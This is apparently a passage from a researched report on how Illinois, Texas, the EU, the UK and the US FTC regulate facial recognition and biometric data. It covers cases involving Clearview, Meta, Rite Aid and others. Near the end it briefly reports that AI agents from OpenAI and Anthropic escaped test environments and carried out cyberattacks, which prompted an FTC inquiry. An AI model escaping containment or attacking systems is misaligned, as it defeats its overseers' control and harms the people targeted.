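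The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on a valuation of $225 million in January 2024. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If every US resident were in the database and filed a claim, someone in Illinois would receive about 70 cents and someone in Ohio about 7 cents, before legal fees. Real payments would be higher because few people file claims, but they would probably be far below the Act's $1,000.

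Public Citizen, the consumer group behind the appeal, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. A bipartisan group of states also objected that the deal contained no injunction, and said Clearview should at least let people in every state opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

Hamilton's court threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 on narrower grounds. Nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share, and all eight original class representatives had refused to sign and been replaced. The court did not object in principle to paying people in equity or to leaving out an injunction. BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction because only the Illinois residents had claims under it. Everyone else's claim rested on unjust enrichment, a general legal doctrine about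 unfair gains, and Hamilton called that claim "speculative".

The case is back in the trial court, and any new deal may differ. The disparity between Illinois and Ohio would still be hard to remove, because Illinois has a specific statute and Ohio has only general law. Clearview has also extended its opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric privacy laws required it.

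### Texas and the attorney general's monopoly

Texas has a similar law, whose current form dates from 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Companies must inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation.

For more than a decade the Texas attorney general brought no major case. In February 2022 Ken Paxton sued Meta over the same Facebook tagging feature that had cost the company $650 million in Illinois. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion in May 2025, but that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the biometric share is unknown. Google had earlier paid $100 million in Illinois over face grouping in Google Photos.

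The two Facebook settlements were surprisingly close per resident, at roughly $51 in Illinois and $46 in Texas. The Illinois money went to users who filed claims and to their lawyers, while the Texas money went to the state.

The timing of the two lawsuits matters more than the amounts recovered. The Illinois plaintiffs sued Facebook in 2015, while its face recognition system was running. Texas sued three months after Facebook announced, in November 2021, that it was closing the system. When only the state can sue, it can choose its targets and spare small employers, but residents depend on the priorities of a single office. In Texas, that office left the law almost unused for 13 years. After Paxton showed he would use it, companies began to take Texas into account as well.

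### What companies changed, and at what cost

The best evidence that these laws change conduct is that companies offer some products in most of the country but withhold them from a few states. In 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app let users match their selfies with faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas. Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owners' faces, in Illinois. Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022, and left out both states in 2024 when it began testing facial recognition against scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. In December 2025, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, introduced a feature called Familiar Faces but withheld it from Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

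In each case the company and product were the same, and the main difference between places was the law. Facebook's national shutdown is weaker evidence of the law's effect. The company said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing concerns about the technology's place in society and unclear rules. It had just paid the Illinois settlement, but a 2019 federal consumer protection order also restricted its use of facial recognition.

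Ring's case shows why a consent rule can work almost like a ban. An employer can ask each worker to sign a release, but a doorbell camera films couriers and neighbours who have no contract with Ring, and the company has no practical way to get their consent before the software analyses their faces.

Some of these changes removed or delayed useful features. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system, blind users lost a feature that told them who appeared in a photo. People in Illinois also got some protections against impersonation scams later than people elsewhere.

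Businesses object mainly to the scale of liability and to the fact that plaintiffs don't have to prove harm. Many defendants had only bought a time clock from a vendor. The total payout could be large even if nobody had misused a fingerprint, and lawyers took a substantial part of it. Mark Denzler, head of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, said the "punitive" law had taken hundreds of millions of dollars out of the economy, according to Beecher Local. He also wants changes to protect data centres, whose operators fear lawsuits over biometric data that their customers collect.

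Supporters answer that no other US privacy law has changed companies' conduct as much. The products that companies withheld from Illinois are evidence for this, though the same products were often missing from Texas, where individuals can't sue. Supporters can also point out that compliance was easy for an employer, which needed a short notice, a signature and a published data-retention schedule. Companies paid much less than the headline figures. White Castle, which had warned of $17 billion in damages, settled for about $9.4 million.

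Both sides have a point, but about different defendants. The argument that damages could ruin a business was strongest when they were counted for every scan of a small workforce, and the amendment has largely resolved that problem. Large consumer companies still face enormous potential damages, and their products changed most visibly. The threat had less effect on employers' basic choice of technology, since they can keep fingerprint clocks if workers sign a form.

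### Suits over AI products

Recent cases test how far the 2008 Act applies to newer software. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to proceed (Bilyk 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Samsung because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The ruling gives developers a reason to keep face data on users' devices, where the developers can't access it. Another panel revived a suit over an eyewear company's virtual try-on tool and wanted more evidence on whether the health care exemption applied (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*).

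Newer lawsuits target voice data. A suit filed in December 2025 accuses Fireflies.AI, whose assistant joins and transcribes online meetings, of creating voiceprints to tell speakers apart. Some of those speakers may never have signed up for the service, which raises the same problem as with Ring's couriers. In September 2026, Amazon and Ring asked a court to dismiss a case over Familiar Faces. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their faces, and that broader state laws cannot create biometric claims "lawmakers did not authorize", as Kimery (2026) puts it in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*. Plaintiffs outside the few states with biometric laws will keep facing this second argument.

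The Act has been harder to apply to AI training data. In 2019 IBM released a collection of about a million online photos with measurements of the faces in them, intended to make facial recognition less biased. Illinois residents whose photos were in the collection sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it. A federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies in 2022, because the Act applies only to conduct that took place mainly in Illinois, and they had handled the data elsewhere. Most AI developers could raise the same defence if they trained their models in another state.

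The Act's definitions set a second limit. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a numerical summary of a face falls outside BIPA if it cannot identify the person. An image model that can describe a face but not identify the person might fall outside the Act for the same reason. A model that recognises named people would be easier to challenge. A plaintiff would have no claim under the Act against a chatbot that handles only text.

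A Texas amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts the development and training of AI models from the state's biometric law unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. It also provides that a photo's presence on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made the photo public. In Illinois, both questions are still left to the courts.

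## The European Union: data protection law, then the AI Act's bans

Unlike Illinois, which wrote a statute for biometric data alone, the European Union first covered such data in a general law on personal information. That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles data about people in the EU, and a companion directive covers the police. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, then banned some biometric practices by name. The same companies and police forces have therefore faced both a strong general law and a specific statute within a few years.

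### Biometric data under the general law

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that comes from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and allows or confirms their unique identification. The template that face recognition software makes from a photo meets this definition, but an ordinary photo does not. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely. The main exceptions are explicit consent, a law that serves a substantial public interest, and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

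The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2023 guidance on police searches that someone who publishes a photo has not published the template that software can extract from it. By that reasoning, a company that copies photos from public web pages cannot rely on the last exception.

Consent does not always make facial recognition lawful either. The German Marshall Fund's *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector* describes a Swedish school that tested the technology for taking attendance. Pupils and parents had agreed, but in 2019 the regulator fined the school anyway, partly because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning everyone who entered some of its shops to find a few people whom courts had barred. Both regulators were able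 to issue these fines without a law that mentioned facial recognition.

Police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, with safeguards, and in most cases only if EU or national law authorises it. Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, which is how Britain got the "strictly necessary" rule that South Wales Police had to meet. The directive does not list the crimes that justify a face search or specify who must approve one.

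### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI tested how far the GDPR reaches, because it had no office in Europe but held images of millions of Europeans' faces. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €20 million that October and ordered it to stop processing the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it held. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), Clearview sent no proof of compliance within the two months it was given, so France added €5.2 million in April 2023.

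The largest fine, €30.5 million, came from the Netherlands in 2024. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the violations. Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data, broke the Article 9 prohibition, did not tell people that it held their data, ignored two requests for access, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The regulator also threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued.

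These fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), in the Dutch trade publication Computable, reported that the French and Greek fines were unpaid. *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (The Star, October 2025) reported an allegation by the Austrian privacy group noyb that Clearview had not paid its EU fines.

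Clearview says it has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). The regulation does apply to a foreign company whose data processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, and the regulators thought Clearview's was. But Clearview did not have to win that argument to avoid paying, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines and there were no European assets to seize. According to noyb, the company did not challenge any of the EU decisions.

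Collecting fines can be slow even when a company has a European headquarters. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. Although payment is delayed, these companies have offices, staff and revenue in Europe that a court can reach. Unlike Clearview, a frontier AI developer that sells subscriptions to Europeans is in the same position.

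General data protection law worked better against Clearview's customers than against Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using the service. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview, its chairman warned that any Dutch organisation using the service would also break the law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview says it now has no customers in the EU. Regulators have thus helped close the European market to the company, but they have not got Europeans' faces removed from its database.

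Two other approaches target the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator considered holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors under a provision of Austria's data protection act that makes some GDPR violations crimes. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that countries already cooperate across borders over stolen bicycles. A criminal case would allow authorities to take measures across the EU, and executives who travelled to Europe could face arrest.

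### The British fight over jurisdiction

Clearview did contest its British fine. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data under the GDPR, which Britain had kept in its own law after leaving the EU. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled for the company in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that Clearview's activities had enough connection with the UK but held that the GDPR did not cover them. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies.

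On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. Its official summary, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), sets out three main conclusions:

- **Activities outside the law.** The exclusion covers only activities over which member states have kept control for themselves. A private company does not fall within it because its processing overlaps with a foreign government's work.
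- **Monitoring.** A company can monitor behaviour without any person watching. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be enough if someone may later use it to profile a person.
- **Other people's monitoring.** The law also applies to a company whose processing is related to monitoring that its customers carry out.

The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that the regulator won on three of its four grounds. The ruling concerned only jurisdiction, so the tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. *The Data Brief*, from 5 Essex Chambers, points out that nearly three and a half years had passed since the fine.

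The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The second argument is plausible because a photo of a face online seldom shows which country the person lives in. To be sure of deleting every UK resident's face, a company might have to delete many others.

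Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, summarises the case against Clearview from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator (the ICO). The charity argues that the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. The question about foreign governments matters only if Clearview's customers alone do the monitoring. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the ICO won completely, it would still have to collect the fine from an American company.

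### Three bans in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a short list of practices in Article 5. The academic commentary *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the European Commission's original proposal had fewer bans. The only biometric practice the proposal banned was real-time identification by police. Negotiators later added bans on scraping, sensitive categorisation and emotion recognition.

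The scraping ban prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. It makes no exception for consent or for police. It is plainly aimed at companies like Clearview, but it is narrower than the GDPR in some ways. The words "create or expand" do not obviously cover a database that nobody adds to any more, whereas the GDPR also restricts storage. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban does not stop a developer from collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people.

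The categorisation ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It would prohibit software that claims to tell from a face whether someone is gay, but not software that sorts people by apparent age. The ban does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets or, more importantly, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", so the police may do some sorting that a shop may not.

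The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover a program that infers emotions only from the text of employees' emails. Under the guidelines, the ban covers a call centre that tracks its staff's emotions through their voices, but not one that tracks its customers' anger. When the European Commission asked for views in 2025, many respondents wanted a wider ban, and some wanted it to cover migration control. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission saw no immediate need to widen the ban, because there was no evidence that the Act's lighter rules were insufficient.

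### Real-time identification by police

The fourth ban caused the most argument. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete prohibition on real-time biometric surveillance in public, and it gave way in the final negotiations that December, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* describes. The Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

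- **Victims and missing people.** Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- **Threats.** They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
- **Suspects.** They may locate or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list of 16, including murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

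Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of the person they seek, with limits on time, place and the people covered. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand, on objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police may not base a decision that harms someone solely on a match, and they must notify the data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use.

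Police may use real-time identification for law enforcement only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law may cover all of the three purposes or only some, and it may set stricter conditions. Ireland and Denmark are largely exempt from these police rules because of their special arrangements under the EU treaties.

London's deployments would not meet the EU's conditions, because the Metropolitan Police approves them itself and uses them to look for suspects in many kinds of offence that are not on the EU's list.

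A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. A firm with €20 million in turnover could be fined at most €1.4 million, while the GDPR's maximum fine for the most serious violations is at least €20 million for a company of any size. A specialist like Clearview could therefore face a smaller maximum fine under the AI Act's ban than under the GDPR. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks a ban may face no fine.

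### Recorded footage and national security

The ban covers only real-time systems. The Act puts searches of recorded footage in a lower category, "high-risk", so developers and users must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, but the crime does not have to be serious. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person, and they may not act against anyone on a match alone. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police.

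Police do not need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. European police would therefore not need a judge's approval to run a search like the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, though the ban on relying solely on a match should stop them from arresting someone on a match alone.

Which of the two regimes applies depends on timing. Under the Act, identification is real-time if it happens without significant delay. This includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. An officer who photographs a crowd and runs the search that evening is therefore probably outside the ban.

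The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. This exclusion would also cover a private contractor that works only for an intelligence service. The GDPR has a similar exclusion, but the Upper Tribunal held that a private company did not fall within it just because of who its customers were. If police borrow a security service's system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

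### Practice since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The rules on enforcement applied only from 2 August 2026. For the 18 months in between, people could in principle ask a national court to stop a banned practice, but regulators had no working system for enforcing the bans. In its May 2026 review, the Commission reported that governments were still choosing their enforcement authorities and that there was little practical experience of the bans. It identified no country that had passed a law to use the police exceptions.

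The ban on real-time identification faced its most serious early test in Hungary. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament prohibited assemblies that broke a law restricting children's access to depictions of homosexuality, in effect banning the Budapest Pride march. Parliament also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, who risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Well over 100,000 people still marched on 28 June 2025. Police then said they would not penalise participants, so none of them had a fine to challenge.

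Attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes the Act lists, so scanning the crowd live would have broken the ban. But Hungarian police could send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photo databases. If they did so after the crowd had dispersed, this would count as a search of recorded footage, and the conditions for such searches were not yet in force.

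General human rights law offers a stronger objection to that kind of search. *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) concerned a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the Moscow metro. Police identified him from images online and apparently used live facial recognition to find him. Without needing a statute on AI, the European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and free expression.

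The conditions for searches of recorded footage have been delayed. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Systems that public authorities already use need not comply until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly, as the compliance company Modulos notes. Until the conditions apply, the main limit on face searches of recorded footage is the 2016 directive.

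The same amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had concluded that the existing bans did not cover these systems. A regulator can apply a broad law to a new practice as soon as it appears, but only new legislation can extend the Article 5 list. This extension came about two years after the Act was adopted.

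### Did the specific bans make the law clearer?

They did so mainly for the police. Under the directive, a force had to judge for itself what was "strictly necessary", and a court might disagree years later. The Act names the crimes, requires independent approval and sets a 24-hour deadline. It also bans emotion recognition at work, which the GDPR left to case-by-case argument, so an employer can no longer justify it by claiming that its staff agreed.

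The case for a specific ban is much weaker for scraping. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and Austria had all found Clearview's conduct unlawful under the GDPR, so there was little doubt that the law already prohibited it. The regulators had trouble collecting the fines, and the AI Act does nothing to solve that. The Act may even reach less far than the GDPR. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. A company with no European customers, whose search results go only to American police, could fall outside both rules while the GDPR still applied to it.

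The AI Act's new terms also create new disputes among lawyers over what counts as "untargeted" scraping or a "significant" delay. The guidelines on Article 5 run to well over 100 pages.

### Do the exceptions permit what general law would have blocked?

The Act's wording partly supports this criticism. Its preamble describes the rules on real-time identification as replacing the directive's general test for biometric data, so police who meet the Act's conditions do not have to satisfy that test separately. However, the preamble also states that the Act does not itself provide a legal basis for processing the data, and Article 5 leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact. A national enabling law must still respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a court could strike it down if it does not.

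Before the AI Act, data protection law sometimes stopped the police from using facial recognition and sometimes did not. In 2021 Italy's regulator refused to approve a live facial recognition system for the police because no Italian law provided for it. In Hamburg the data protection commissioner ordered police to delete a database of faces from the 2017 G20 protests, but an administrative court overturned the order in 2019. The AI Act still requires a national law of the kind Italy lacked, and Italy's parliament could have tried to pass one before 2024 as well.

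The exceptions gave governments a new argument that such a law is valid. Before the Act, opponents could say that scanning everyone in a square to find one person was never strictly necessary, and a court might have agreed. A government can now answer that the EU's own legislators accepted the practice for 16 kinds of crime. The exceptions are less of a concern for commercial uses, because the Act expressly leaves Article 9 of the GDPR in place for biometric data processed for purposes other than law enforcement (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). A supermarket that wanted to scan its customers would face the same objection as Mercadona did in 2021.

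## The Federal Trade Commission: from Rite Aid's cameras to AI developers

Spain's regulator could fine Mercadona for scanning its shoppers because European data protection law covers almost every kind of business. The United States has no comparable general privacy law. The nearest federal substitute is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had secretly run facial recognition in its shops. In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers under the same section.

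### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Section 5 originally covered only unfair competition. In 1938, Congress added consumer protection language that applies to most businesses and does not mention any specific technology. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

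The Commission can charge a company with unfairness even if the company has made no false statement. In the late 1970s the Commission tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children, and Congress reacted so angrily that in 1980 the agency adopted a narrower test for unfairness. Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1994. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

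Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, so shoppers whom Rite Aid wrongly accused could not sue under it. Illinois's biometric privacy law, by contrast, lets individuals sue.

### The test applied to Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops, mostly in large cities, between 2012 and 2020. The FTC (2023) described how the system worked in a complaint filed in federal court in Pennsylvania. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested its allegations.

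Rite Aid staff uploaded pictures of people they suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and the company told security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Cameras scanned everyone who came in, and when the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, the alert included an instruction to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally did not include the software's confidence score.

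One picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another in May 2020. By July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in shops in or near Los Angeles. A shoplifter from the Bronx is very unlikely to turn up in a Los Angeles pharmacy, so comparing customers with suspects from the other side of the country mainly added chances of a false match.

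The Commission had plenty of evidence of injury. Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families, and sent them away without their medicines. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The Commission has traditionally been reluctant to treat emotional distress alone as substantial injury, but these customers also lost access to medicine and risked arrest.

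Customers could not reasonably avoid any of this because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and ordered its staff not to mention them. A sign at the door would have weakened this argument but not defeated it, because an innocent customer cannot know that she resembles someone on a watchlist.

The benefits are the hardest part of the test to assess. Preventing theft has some value to honest customers, who may otherwise pay higher prices. The complaint asserts that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, without estimating how much theft the cameras prevented. The Commission could afford to do this because it did not condemn facial recognition in shops as such. It accused Rite Aid of five failures to take reasonable precautions:

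- It did not consider the risks of false matches, including the higher risks for some races and for women.
- It did not test the software or ask its vendors about accuracy, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.
- It let staff upload blurry and badly lit pictures against its own policy.
- It barely trained the employees who used the system.
- It did not track false matches. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

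The only benefit of skipping a test is the money saved, which is small compared with the harm of a wrongful search. If the Commission had challenged the technology itself, it would have had to weigh all the theft that the cameras deterred.

The complaint treated unequal risk as part of the injury, although Section 5 does not mention race. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

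### What Rite Aid agreed to

Under the settlement, which the commissioners approved 3–0, Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If it later used any automated biometric system for security, it would have to test the system, notify people it put on a watchlist, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The FTC's announcement also lists an order to delete the pictures and any algorithms that Rite Aid or its vendors had built from them. It lists no fine or payments to customers; Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time.

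VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes the company as saying it had only piloted the technology in a limited number of shops and had stopped more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The ban therefore changed nothing in its shops when it was announced. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

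The order had more value as a warning. The FTC told other companies that the case showed the need to test and monitor such systems. But the order's detailed duties bound only Rite Aid, so another retailer could ignore them until the Commission investigated it too.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

The order to delete algorithms followed a 2021 precedent involving Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The app used facial recognition to group pictures by the people in them. Everalbum told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. According to the Commission, the feature was on by default for most users until April 2019. From May 2018, Everalbum had given a choice only to people in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the EU, where specific biometric or data protection laws applied.

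Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos to help develop facial recognition software, which it sold to businesses, and it kept photos from closed accounts. The final order in May 2021 required it to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, contained similar terms, but the Everalbum order was a stronger precedent because Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed and Everalbum still had a product.

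Deletion is a stronger remedy than a small fine because the company cannot keep the advantage it gained from the data. It would be far more drastic for a frontier model because developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of one part of the enormous mixture of text and images used in training. If the Commission proved that a developer had obtained some of that data by deceiving its users, full deletion could destroy a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A judge might well think that disproportionate, though the threat could still give the Commission a strong position in negotiations.

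Deletion is also badly targeted as a safety measure because it depends on how the company got the data, not on what the model can do. The Commission could seek deletion of a harmless model because its developer broke a privacy promise, but the remedy doesn't obviously apply to a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

### Late orders, little money and changing commissioners

The Commission usually acts after people have been hurt. Rite Aid's system ran for about eight years, and the order came more than three years after the system stopped. The Act lets the Commission ask a federal judge to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, but the Commission has to know about the plan and have evidence that it is unlawful. The Commission can also write rules for a whole industry, but the procedure is so slow that the agency mostly relies on settlements with individual companies.

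Settlements have to be specific as well. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to overhaul its data security without clearly stating how. An order that only required a developer to make its models "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason.

The Supreme Court removed the Commission's quickest way to recover money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A judge had ordered a payday lender's businesses to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the provision the Commission had relied on allows injunctions but not repayment. The agency can still seek refunds, but it generally has to complete its own administrative process first and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

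Companies that break an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. A first order therefore works partly by exposing a company to penalties for later violations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be under an FTC order, so a first finding of unfairness might cost either company little beyond legal fees and the required changes.

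A change of commissioners can also undo an order. In 2024 the Commission accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated thousands of them. The order barred the company from selling any service for writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, dissented, arguing that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. President Trump made him chair in January 2025, and that July the administration's AI plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, a year after it became final.

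Section 5 did not change between the two decisions. Its broad wording allowed both, so a developer that wants to know what the law requires has to follow the views of the Commission's current majority as well as the text.

### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

Ferguson's Commission has since taken a harder line on the largest developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate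 AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Section 5 generally does not reach genuine non-profits, so the Commission would find it hard to bring a case against METR. It can still demand METR's records as evidence about others.

On 14 October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages. The Commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It seems to want to compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew.

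OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The first reports carried no statement from Anthropic. On the same day, a group of eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Such state laws often allow penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 generally does not.

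The Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but an FTC spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It had also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

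Curi thought the Commission's focus appeared to confirm that warning. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and the other recipients of testimony demands are unknown. Anthropic's fear is easier to understand given its other disputes with the government, including the June export-control order.

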